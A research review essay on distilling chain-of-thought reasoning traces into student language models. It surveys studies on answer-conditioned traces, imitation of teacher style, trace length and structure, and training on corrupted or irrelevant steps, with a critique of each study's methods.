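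Some of the training texts had hardly any search to record. DeepSeek also wanted short traces for trivial sums, so it had DeepSeek-V3 write them, modeled on a few examples. In one example, the trace for 5 + 4 begins with a sentence about needing to add the two numbers, then starts with 5 and adds 4 to get 9. A model of that size can presumably produce the 9 without writing any of this.

In the larger set that DeepSeek later used for the R1-Distill models, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the traces for some questions outside mathematics and programming. DeepSeek asked it for short paragraphs, a natural conversational tone and an opening that considers who the user is and what they need. DeepSeek calls the results "artificial reasoning traces" but reports that they helped the model notice format requirements and interpret requests. The traces may therefore have been useful working, even though DeepSeek specified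 their form in advance.

In the reinforcement learning that followed the cold start, DeepSeek continued to encourage readable traces by rewarding the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer to read one language. The drop suggests that less readable traces may have been slightly more useful for solving problems.

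### Traces written with the answer in view

When a teacher fails to solve a problem, filtering for correct answers leaves no trace to train on. A common remedy is to give the teacher the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method from 2022, does this for problems that the model could not solve unaided. The resulting text, called an answer-conditioned trace, easily passes the filter because the correct answer was supplied before the reasoning was written.

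Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how giving a model the answer before it writes its traces affects training on those traces. Qwen3-8B, which served as both teacher and student, wrote traces for the same 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. Lee and colleagues kept only traces that ended in the correct answer. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each set in the same way and tested both students on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

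| Training texts for Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 95.2% |
| Answer hidden from the author | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, with a request to reason towards it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive first | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, with one of two neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

The student trained on answer-conditioned traces scored 16.2 points lower than the student trained on ordinary traces, averaged over three training runs. The gap was zero on the easiest level of MATH-500 and reached 27.2 points on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The answer-conditioned traces were usually shorter, but length doesn't explain the gap. Lee and colleagues cut each ordinary trace to the length of its counterpart and trained a student on the shortened traces, and it still scored 95.0%.

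The instruction mattered much more than whether the model saw the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student regained 11.8 of the 16.2 points. The student regained even more with the neutral instructions, which left the answer visible but didn't ask the model to reason towards it.

Lee and colleagues then looked at where the final answer first appeared in each trace. It appeared within the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% of the ordinary ones. They split the answer-conditioned traces at that cutoff and trained a separate student on each group. The student trained on the 438 traces with early answers reached 64.2% accuracy, and the student trained on the other 497 reached 86.2%.

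The problems in the two groups might have differed in difficulty, so Lee and colleagues also trained students on the ordinary traces for the same problems. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%. Subtracting this difference leaves a gap of 21.2 points that the problems don't explain. The gap averaged 16.9 points over three runs.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues deleted the line in each of the 438 traces that first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. Much of the harm therefore came from stating the answer before the text had established it.

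The damaged student also learned some of the habit. On test problems, where no prompt contained the answer, its eventual answer appeared in the first fifth of the trace 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the student trained on ordinary traces. Among the damaged student's wrong answers, the share was 74.2%. This looks like an early guess followed by a defence of it. But the damaged student wrote longer traces, so a fifth of its text covers more words. When the comparison used a fixed number of characters instead, on problems that the students solved, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. The damaged student also gave no usable answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

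The formula for the author's hidden thoughts helps explain the damage. Filtering ordinary traces for correct answers also selects them by their answer, but the model could have written every surviving trace from the question alone. When the answer is in the prompt, the model can write texts that would be very improbable without it, such as one opening with the correct result to a hard problem. The student then has to learn to write that opening from the question, but the text doesn't include the working that would produce it.

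When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight reasoning models, each trained on its own traces, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was largest for models that stated the answer much earlier when they could see it. The model with the smallest loss, one of the R1-Distill models, stated the answer no earlier than usual. The loss was about 9 points on programming, and there was none on two multiple-choice benchmarks. In a version closer to STaR, adding answer-conditioned traces only for the problems that Qwen3-8B had failed lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%.

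These losses measure how useful a text is for training, not whether it records how its author found the answer. For example, the traces with one line deleted trained a fairly good student, even though their author wrote them with the answer in view. An early answer doesn't prove that a trace is a justification, since about a quarter of the ordinary traces also stated the answer in the first fifth. On an easy problem, a model can reach the answer quickly and spend the rest of the trace checking it.

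### Swapping the answer

A more direct test is to show the author a wrong answer. This should have little effect if the reasoning in the trace determines its conclusion, but should change the conclusion if the trace merely supports whatever answer the prompt contained.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, including a form in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has the correct answer in its prompt. Ma and colleagues replaced that answer with a randomly chosen wrong one and let the teacher write a full trace. They counted how often the trace ended in the wrong answer they had supplied, using 44 science questions and 40 biology questions.

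| Teacher | Science (44 questions) | Biology (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the prompt | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Rate expected by chance | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Comparison teacher, no answer in the prompt | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Rate expected by chance | 15.8% | 14.0% |

The rate expected by chance is $(1-a)/(C-1)$, where $a$ is the teacher's accuracy and $C$ is the number of options. For example, a teacher that gets 52.7% of four-option questions right gets 47.3% wrong. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it will choose each one 15.8% of the time.

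The teacher followed the wrong answer on 26 science questions and 25 biology questions. With samples this small, the true rates could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower, but even the lower rates would be several times the rate expected by chance. In many of these traces, then, the supplied answer determined the conclusion, and the teacher wrote reasoning to support it. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the correct option is C, but the prompt supplies A, and the teacher explains why A is right and the others are wrong.

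The comparison teacher's result was almost guaranteed, because it never received the wrong answer and so had nothing to follow. It differed from the student by a *soft prompt*, a learned sequence of numbers placed before the question. The first teacher's result is more informative. It did not follow the wrong answer in roughly 40% of cases, so an author who can see an answer may still work out a different one. Ma and colleagues didn't test mathematics, where a model might find it harder to write a plausible derivation of a wrong number, or might make a mistake that leads to it.

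Ma and colleagues' own training data also contained answer-conditioned texts. The original biology examples had only a placeholder that named the correct option, and the tool-use examples had only the actions to take. Ma and colleagues therefore gave a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, each question with its verified answer and asked it for a faithful derivation. The soft-prompt teacher is not given the answer during distillation, but for these two subjects its soft prompts were trained on texts generated from the answer. The biology student still improved from 32% to 62% on a test of 50 questions. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' study, which found no harm on multiple-choice questions, although Ma and colleagues did not train a student on biology texts written without the answer.

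### Which texts are derivations?

| Training text | What the author knew before writing | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution to a simple exercise | Possibly the answer | Close to a derivation |
| Published human solution to a hard problem | The answer and the successful method | Justification |
| The volunteers' detailed accounts | Usually the answer and the method | Reconstruction of a derivation |
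| Teacher trace from the question alone | Only what the teacher could work out internally | Derivation, as far as the written steps go |
| R1's cold-start traces | R1-Zero had only the question; those who rewrote its traces had the full solution | Edited derivation |
| Answer-conditioned trace | The answer | Usually a justification, sometimes a derivation |

The reasoning samples used to train the R1-Distill models count as derivations in the table's sense, because the teacher model wrote them while working out answers from the questions alone. But the teacher had first learned to write from the cold-start traces, so the samples are in a style that DeepSeek's annotators helped to design.

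## Which features of the teacher's writing does the student take over?

A student might pick up the teacher's wording, its habit of checking results, the length of its traces or the order of its steps. Researchers have measured each of these by comparing texts, or the probabilities that models give to texts, so the measurements show how well a student simulates its teacher's writing, but not how the student finds its answers.

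### Words that signal a change of mind

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. Their teacher, the openly available model Kimi K3, wrote traces for 40,000 reactions. The researchers then counted phrases that suggest backtracking, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively".

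| Source of the traces | Traces with any backtracking | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's training texts | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after SFT | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Student after two further rounds on its own outputs | 14.6% | 0.33 |

Before training, the model's outputs averaged 3,934 tokens, which works out to about 47 backtracking phrases each. After SFT, a typical trace had fewer than 500 tokens, and only about one in eight contained a backtracking phrase. In this case, imitation removed backtracking, which makes a trace sound like a person thinking, because the training texts lacked it.

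The texts also differed from the way Kimi K3 would solve such a problem. Its prompt included the recorded product, so these were answer-conditioned traces. The prompt also asked for 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings, such as the type of reaction and its mechanism. The training set included the text Kimi K3 returned but not its internal reasoning. The traces rarely backtrack, and Aneesh and colleagues say that either the visible product or the request for a short, structured text could explain this, but they did not separate the two. The student learned to write as if explaining a known product, and it kept that style on test questions where it had to find the product itself.

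The student also learned some chemistry, since its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. Training on the same traces raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above the 57.4% that Kimi K3 scored when it had to predict the products. Because both students copied the same traces, the style of the traces cannot explain the gap between 31.0% and 79.0%. Copying the traces' brevity may even have helped the larger model, because fewer than half of its outputs had reached an answer within the token limit before training.

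Aneesh and colleagues brought the lost phrases back with a prompt. When they told the smaller student to consider at least two possible products, its backtracking rose from 0.27 to 0.66 phrases per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy did not change significantly. When they told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 31.0% of its correct answers and corrected only 6.3% of its wrong ones. They conclude that the student can mimic reconsidering without doing it constructively. The second test was hard, though, because the chat format deleted the earlier trace before the model replied, so it could see its previous answer but not the steps behind it.

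The phrase count is a rough measure. The list includes "instead", "rather than" and "actually", which often appear in ordinary explanations. Nobody has compared the counts with human judgements of when a trace changes course. But these problems are unlikely to explain a fall from 11.9 to 0.27.

Students also match teachers that use such language freely. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) counted words in answers to AIME 2024 problems and found that a distilled model's word frequencies clearly resembled those of its teacher, R1. The resemblance was strongest for logical connectors and "anthropomorphic tokens", the paper's term for words that give the text a human voice.

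### Tracing each sentence to a model

Word counts cannot tell whether a sentence came from the teacher or was something the student would have written anyway. To find out, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, let a distilled student answer test questions and then scored each of its sentences with three models: the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled student. All three read the same question and the same preceding text. If a model gives the $K$ tokens of a sentence the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$, its score for the sentence is their geometric mean:

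$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k\right)$$

The score is $p = e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the imitation loss on that sentence, so the loss of 0.239 in the pencil example corresponds to a score of 0.79.

Let $p_T$ be the teacher's score, $p_S$ the original student's and $p_D$ the distilled student's. Liu and colleagues apply four rules in order:

1. A sentence is *shared* if no two of the scores differ by more than $\alpha$.
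2. Otherwise, it is a *teacher sentence* if $p_T - p_S > \beta$.
3. It is a *student sentence* if $p_S - p_T > \beta$.
4. Any other sentence is *boosted*: the teacher and the original student roughly agree about it, but the distilled student's score is different, and usually higher.

They set $\alpha$ to 0.1 after asking ten people which differences on a chart looked negligible. They chose $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the model and the test, to minimize overlap between the categories. The invented scores below show how the rules would sort sentences about the pencils with both thresholds at 0.1.

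| Sentence | $p_T$ | $p_S$ | $p_D$ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 = 36." | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Shared |
| "Okay, so I need to find how many good pencils remain." | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.70 | Teacher |
| "Let me double-check the subtraction." | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Boosted |
| "Therefore, the number of good pencils is 31." | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Student |

Liu and colleagues analysed three distilled models: the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, an 8-billion-parameter student of a later version of R1, and LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 800 examples from several teachers. The test questions came from AIME 2024 and GPQA-D, a set of difficult science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of sentences on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a trace, where the model analyses the question and plans what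 to do, and the share of boosted sentences rose quickly after that.

The 70% figure probably overstates how much distillation transferred. The distilled student wrote all the sentences, so it would often give them the highest score even if training had changed little, which inflates the boosted category. The original student's limits can also inflate the teacher category. In the 7-billion-parameter model, teacher sentences became dominant after about 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trace this to the starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose effective context is about that long. Beyond that point, the original student may give a low probability to any sensible continuation, so even an ordinary sentence can count as the teacher's. The other two students started from models that handle longer texts and showed no such change.

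Even so, the method detects something specific to the teacher. When Liu and colleagues scored the sentences of a student of R1 with an unrelated model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of R1, teacher sentences became the rarest category.

They also sorted the sentences by whether they carry out a step, check earlier work or change direction. Nearly all shared sentences carry out a step. Sentences that check work or change direction already appeared among the student sentences and were more common among the boosted ones. Much of the self-questioning in a distilled trace may therefore be a tendency the student already had and training strengthened. That would fit with R1-Zero, which came to write "wait" more often without any reasoning texts to imitate.

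Copying the teacher's more distinctive sentences seems to go with better performance. In the two smaller models, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones, and boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. This might only be because models check more and fail more on hard problems. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a training experiment where they chose the response with the most teacher sentences for each question. Across four teacher-student pairs, this raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing at random. This method also favours long responses, but it did better than choosing the longest.

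The categories record which model would have been likely to write a sentence, so they cannot tell the working student from the reciting student.

### Trace length and human reaction times

De Varda and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR write longer traces on problems that take people longer to solve. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) later asked whether students inherit this pattern, in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* The first Chinese idiom in the title refers to someone who tries to copy how the people of Handan walk, fails, and forgets their own way of walking. The second describes a pupil who surpasses the teacher.

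Hu and colleagues tested 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six R1-Distill students, and six instruction-tuned models from the same families for comparison. Each model solved problems from six tasks for which human reaction times were available. The tasks were arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, relations such as who is taller than whom, and everyday judgements about causes. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the logarithms of trace length and human reaction time. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two logarithms rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

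They also compared the models with one another. For each task, they rescaled each model's log trace lengths to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which leaves only the pattern of longer and shorter traces within the task. They then joined each model's patterns across tasks into a "difficulty fingerprint" and correlated the fingerprints across models.

| Models | Length and reaction time | Fingerprint match with people | Fingerprint match with R1 |
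|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 0.640 | 0.52 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.558 | not given | not given |
| Six comparison models | 0.534 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Six R1-Distill students | 0.341 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The students' traces were about as long overall as the teacher's. Hu and colleagues divided each student's token counts by R1's average for the same task, and the ratios averaged close to 1. The spread of lengths was also similar. But the students did not write their longest traces on the problems where R1 or people needed the most time. Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on the form of reasoning without its function, and that models learn to allocate effort as people do through reinforcement, not imitation.

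The evidence for that conclusion has several weaknesses. Trace length is a crude measure of effort because it includes restated questions, repeated checks and anything written after the model has settled on its answer. Hu and colleagues also measured length differently across models, counting only the text inside the reasoning markers for R1 and the students but the whole response to the instruction "Let's think step by step" for the comparison models. Each model produced one trace per problem, and the consistency task has only 20 problems, so a single correlation on that task has a standard error of about 0.2.

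The groups are also small. The difference between students and comparison models has a reported $p$-value of 0.011, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 1% of the time if the groups did not really differ. The test statistics are consistent with counting each model's result on each task as a separate observation, which gives 36 per group. Six results from one model are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

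Hu and colleagues' claim of "negative transfer", that students perform worse after distillation than before it, has a more serious problem, because most of the comparison models are not the ones the students started from. According to DeepSeek's list, only the 70-billion-parameter student began from the instruction-tuned model used in the comparison. The other five began from pretrained checkpoints without instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models so that differences in the ability to follow instructions would not distort the results. That makes sense for comparing two ways of training a model, but it cannot show that distillation erased something, because the pretrained checkpoints might have scored 0.2 rather than 0.53 and then improved.

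The claim about reinforcement is weak for a different reason. DeepSeek-V3, which Hu and colleagues treat as an ordinary chat model, reached 0.558, so a model can get most of the way to R1's 0.640 without R1's training. The study also includes no small model trained by reinforcement as R1 was. Hu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning fails because it gives filler words and crucial steps equal weight. But the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1 scores each attempt as a whole, so filler in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Another possible explanation is that small students make mistakes where R1 does not. Recovering from a mistake makes a trace longer, even on a problem that people find easy.

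### The constant multiplier

Hu and colleagues also propose a "linear inflation law", according to which a student takes the comparison model's output and stretches it by a fixed factor of about 2.44. They did not fit this factor to length alone. They divided each model's average number of tokens by its accuracy, and then fitted a line through the origin:

$$\frac{\bar{C}_{\text{student}}}{A_{\text{student}}} \approx 2.44 \times \frac{\bar{C}_{\text{comparison}}}{A_{\text{comparison}}}$$

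Here $\bar{C}$ is the average token count and $A$ is the accuracy. The students' accuracy averaged 90.0% and the comparison models' 85.7%, so a ratio of 2.44 would correspond to traces roughly 2.6 times as long.

A constant multiplier cannot explain the drop in correlation, however. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as many tokens as its comparison model on every problem, its log length would be higher by the same amount each time:

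$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log C + 0.89$$

Adding a constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged, so the students' correlation would also have been 0.534. The fall to 0.341 must come from problems where the multiplier was larger or smaller than average. The fitted line may describe averages well, but it does not support the claim that students lengthen their traces by the same factor at every difficulty.

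### The order of moves within a trace

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) measured the structure of traces instead of their length. One test was the Game of 24, in which the solver must combine four numbers to make 24. With 3, 11, 11 and 12, a trace might first try 11 + 11 − 3 + 12, which gives 31, then return to the start and find (3 − 11 ÷ 11) × 12 = 24.

Zeng and colleagues represent such a trace as a tree. The starting numbers are the root, each partial solution is a node, and each attempt is a branch. They also record how the trace moves around the tree, labelling every move as a calculation, a verification or a backtrack. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, converts the traces. On 82 traces whose correct structure people had checked, its trees and moves scored about 0.94 on the similarity measures described below. On mathematics problems from MATH-500, human judges accepted 80% or 81%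 of single conversions, depending on the model that wrote the trace.

*Tree similarity* compares how two traces divide up a problem. It counts how many nodes one would have to insert or delete to turn one tree into the other:

$$\text{Sim}_T = 1 - \frac{\text{insertions and deletions}}{\text{nodes in the larger tree}}$$

If the teacher's tree has seven nodes and the student's lacks three of them but is otherwise the same, the similarity is $1 - 3/7$, or 0.57. *Jump similarity* compares how often each type of move follows each other type, for example how often a verification follows a calculation. Zeng and colleagues calculate these probabilities for each trace, then subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities, from 1. Traces with the same probabilities score 1.

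The table compares R1 with Qwen2.5-14B and with the R1-Distill model of the same size. The last column shows the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that distillation closed.

| Test and measure | Qwen2.5-14B and R1 | Distilled model and R1 | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, tree | 0.715 | 0.728 | 5% |
| MATH-500, jump | 0.771 | 0.878 | 47% |
| Game of 24, tree | 0.360 | 0.426 | 10% |
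| Game of 24, jump | 0.873 | 0.905 | 25% |

The distilled model was closer to the teacher on all four measures. The gain in tree similarity on MATH-500 is so small that errors in the conversion could explain it. MATH-500 problems usually have only one or two workable routes, so two models can divide them up similarly without any training. The gains in jump similarity are more convincing. Zeng and colleagues also report that distilled models took over R1's broader exploration, verification and backtracking. The share of attempts within a trace that reached a correct answer did not improve.

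Some of this copying happens without training. When Zeng and colleagues put one to three of R1's traces into the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, jump similarity to R1 on MATH-500 rose steadily with the number of examples. Tree similarity showed no clear trend, and accuracy did not consistently improve. A few examples were enough to make the models more like R1 in when they checked and turned back, but had little effect on how they broke a problem into parts.

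### How the length and structure results fit together

On Hu and colleagues' fingerprint measure, the students were slightly less like R1 than the comparison models were (0.32 against 0.39), but the difference was not statistically significant. On Zeng and colleagues' measures, a student was more like R1 than Qwen2.5-14B was. Both results can be true of the same models, as an invented example with four problems shows. The table lists trace lengths in tokens for the problems, ordered by human reaction time.

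| Problem | Teacher | Student | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest for people) | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 (slowest for people) | 800 | 400 | 400 |

Suppose that the teacher and the student check every calculation and the comparison model never checks anything. The student's traces have the same four lengths as the teacher's, averaging 375 tokens, but these lengths occur on different problems, and the correlation between the student's and teacher's log lengths is 0. The comparison model's correlation with the teacher is 1, because it writes half as much as the teacher on every problem. Jump similarity gives the opposite ranking, with a value of 1 for the student, which alternates between calculations and checks just as the teacher does, and a lower value for the comparison model.

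On this reading, students learn what kind of step usually comes next and roughly how long a trace should be, but they learn less well which problems need extra work. The imitation loss makes this plausible, since a phrase such as "let me check" follows a finished calculation in thousands of training texts. Whether another check is worthwhile depends more on the problem and on how likely the student is to have made a mistake, and the teacher's text contains no information about the student's mistakes.

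The two studies used different problems, however, and Hu and colleagues' tasks were much easier for the models than the Game of 24. Zeng and colleagues also note that their measures don't capture the content of the steps, so two traces can have identical trees but contain different mathematics. A better test would apply both studies' measures to the same traces and compare each student with the checkpoint it started from.

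## Do the steps have to be correct or relevant for the training to work?

Students usually answer more accurately after fine-tuning on traces, possibly because they learn to carry out the steps they write. Researchers can test whether the gain depends on correct and relevant steps by damaging the steps in the training texts while leaving the answers correct. If students gain as much from wrong or irrelevant steps, the gain is not evidence for or against the claim that they carry out the steps they write, since one student might use its correct steps while another reaches the same score by ignoring its wrong ones.

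### Traces that belong to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes, where a program can check every step. Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. It ranks each cell $n$ by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

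where $g$ is the number of moves from the start and $h$ is the number of rows plus columns between the cell and the goal. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the neighbouring cell (1, 4) has $g = 1$ and $h = 2$, so $f = 3$. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest $f$, moves it to a closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it reaches the goal. The trace records each of these operations with the cell's coordinates and costs.

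Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters, starting from random values, so the models had no earlier training to draw on. Some models learned from 500,000 mazes with the correct A\* traces and paths. Others learned from the same mazes and paths, but with each trace swapped for that of a different maze. The researchers used two kinds of training maze: Wilson mazes, which have no loops, and Searchformer-style mazes, which have randomly placed walls and can have loops. They tested every model on 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

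| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (no loops) | Drunkard's walk (loops) | Searchformer-style (loops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

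Students trained on Wilson mazes did about as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, and the other students did better with swapped traces, including on kinds of maze they had never seen. A second pair of Searchformer-style students, started from different random values, showed the same pattern. But students trained on swapped traces never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. Most of their traces started from the wrong cell or went through a wall. These students wrote plausible searches of other mazes, so their traces could not be reports of how they found the path.

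It is unclear why irrelevant traces helped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. In a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them. But a swapped trace still shows information that holds for every maze: which cells are neighbours and how costs change from one cell to the next. It also gives the model more positions at which to compute, as filler tokens do.

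Students trained on correct traces may have done worse because they used the traces. Across the five tests, the Searchformer-style student trained on correct traces produced malformed text in 31.1% of its traces, against 4.5% for its swapped counterpart. A faulty trace will make a student fail if it reads its path off the trace, but not if it has learned to ignore the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test this explanation.

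They did repeat the main experiment with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, using 50,000 Wilson mazes and traces written in English sentences.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
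| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues say these results largely agree with those from the small models, because the student trained on swapped traces did much better than the untrained model. But training on paths alone produced nearly all of that improvement. Training on swapped traces gave no clear gain over paths alone, and it gave worse results than training on correct traces on all five tests. On tests where traces clearly helped, such as the depth-first mazes, only traces that belonged to the maze did so.

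Training on irrelevant steps also made a pretrained model worse at mathematics. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview that ended in correct answers. This raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2% to 66.3%. (The paper gives the first average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.) When they instead fine-tuned the model on traces with every step replaced by steps from other problems, it averaged 44.5%, lower than before fine-tuning.

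A swapped maze trace is at least a coherent search of one maze, whereas the inserted steps came from many different problems, so a "Case 2" could appear without a "Case 1". The answer to a maze is also a long path, which a student may be able to work out cell by cell as it writes. A mathematics answer is usually a single number, so the student has to do more of the work in the trace.

### Wrong numbers, wrong order and wrong facts

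Li and colleagues damaged the same traces in several other ways. They also trained a student on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers.

| Change to the training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
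| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

They conclude that students need the structure of a trace but are largely unaffected by errors within its steps. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, which gives the averages a standard error of about 3 points, so most of the differences among the better scores could be due to chance. The losses from deleting or replacing every step are too large to be due to chance. The result for wrong final answers is weak evidence about wrong steps, because a long trace with a single mistake can end in a wrong answer.

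Students trained on structurally damaged traces also imitated the language of reconsideration. After training on shuffled traces, the student began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had written anything to reconsider. A student trained on traces with 67% of their steps deleted used such phrases 45 times as often as the original model, but its accuracy did not improve.

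The imitation loss suggests why random digits did so little harm until every digit was random. Suppose each digit has a probability $q$ of replacement by a random digit from 0 to 9, which will be the original one time in ten. The correct digit then appears with probability

$$1 - q + \frac{q}{10} = 1 - 0.9q$$

and each of the nine wrong digits with probability $q/10$. At $q = 0.7$, these are 0.37 and 0.07. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match them, so the correct digit is still its most likely choice by more than five to one. At $q = 1$, all ten digits have a probability of 0.10, and the text contains no information about the arithmetic.

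The calculation is idealised, since the earlier digits that the student reads are damaged too. The collapse to 2.7% may also have a simpler cause. If the digits in the final answers were randomised too, the students learned to give random answers. Li and colleagues say they left the final solution intact when they moved or deleted steps, but they do not say whether they did so when they randomised digits.

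Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested traces containing false statements of fact. A question in their CoTemp dataset might list a person's jobs with dates and ask which employer the person worked for during another job. The researchers used a set of rules to produce short traces that named the type of overlap and quoted the relevant fact. For the incorrect traces, they substituted the wrong type and the wrong fact but kept the right answer. They did the same with MARCO, which contains real search queries and web passages, and bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises.

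| Dataset and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.33% | 52.88% | 63.88% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.65% | 39.55% | 45.58% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.88% | 82.02% | 79.30% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.41% | 95.21% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.41% | 86.17% |

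Incorrect traces did better than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. But correct traces rarely improved on training with answers alone. They produced a large gain only for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where the gain from incorrect traces was about three-quarters as large.

In one example, Llama-3.2-1B, trained on incorrect traces, was asked where Morus Hasratyan worked while employed by Haigazian University. It wrote that the relevant fact was his work for a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia", which that fact does not support.

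However, training on wrong facts did not always teach students to write wrong facts. On CoTemp, the two smaller students trained this way still quoted the right fact in 56.9% and 73.6% of cases. On MARCO, they did so more often than the students trained on correct traces. Either the students trained on wrong facts partly ignored the errors in their training texts, or the check on retrieved facts was lenient. Either explanation makes the comparison between correct and incorrect traces less clear-cut.

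### When students learn from correct steps

Correct training texts do not guarantee correct steps either. For the small model trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces, 97.7% of correct paths on such mazes followed a completely valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues stress that this is below 100%, but it is high for a test in which one faulty operation invalidates a trace thousands of tokens long.

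The link between correct paths and valid traces weakened on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, a student trained on A\* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%.

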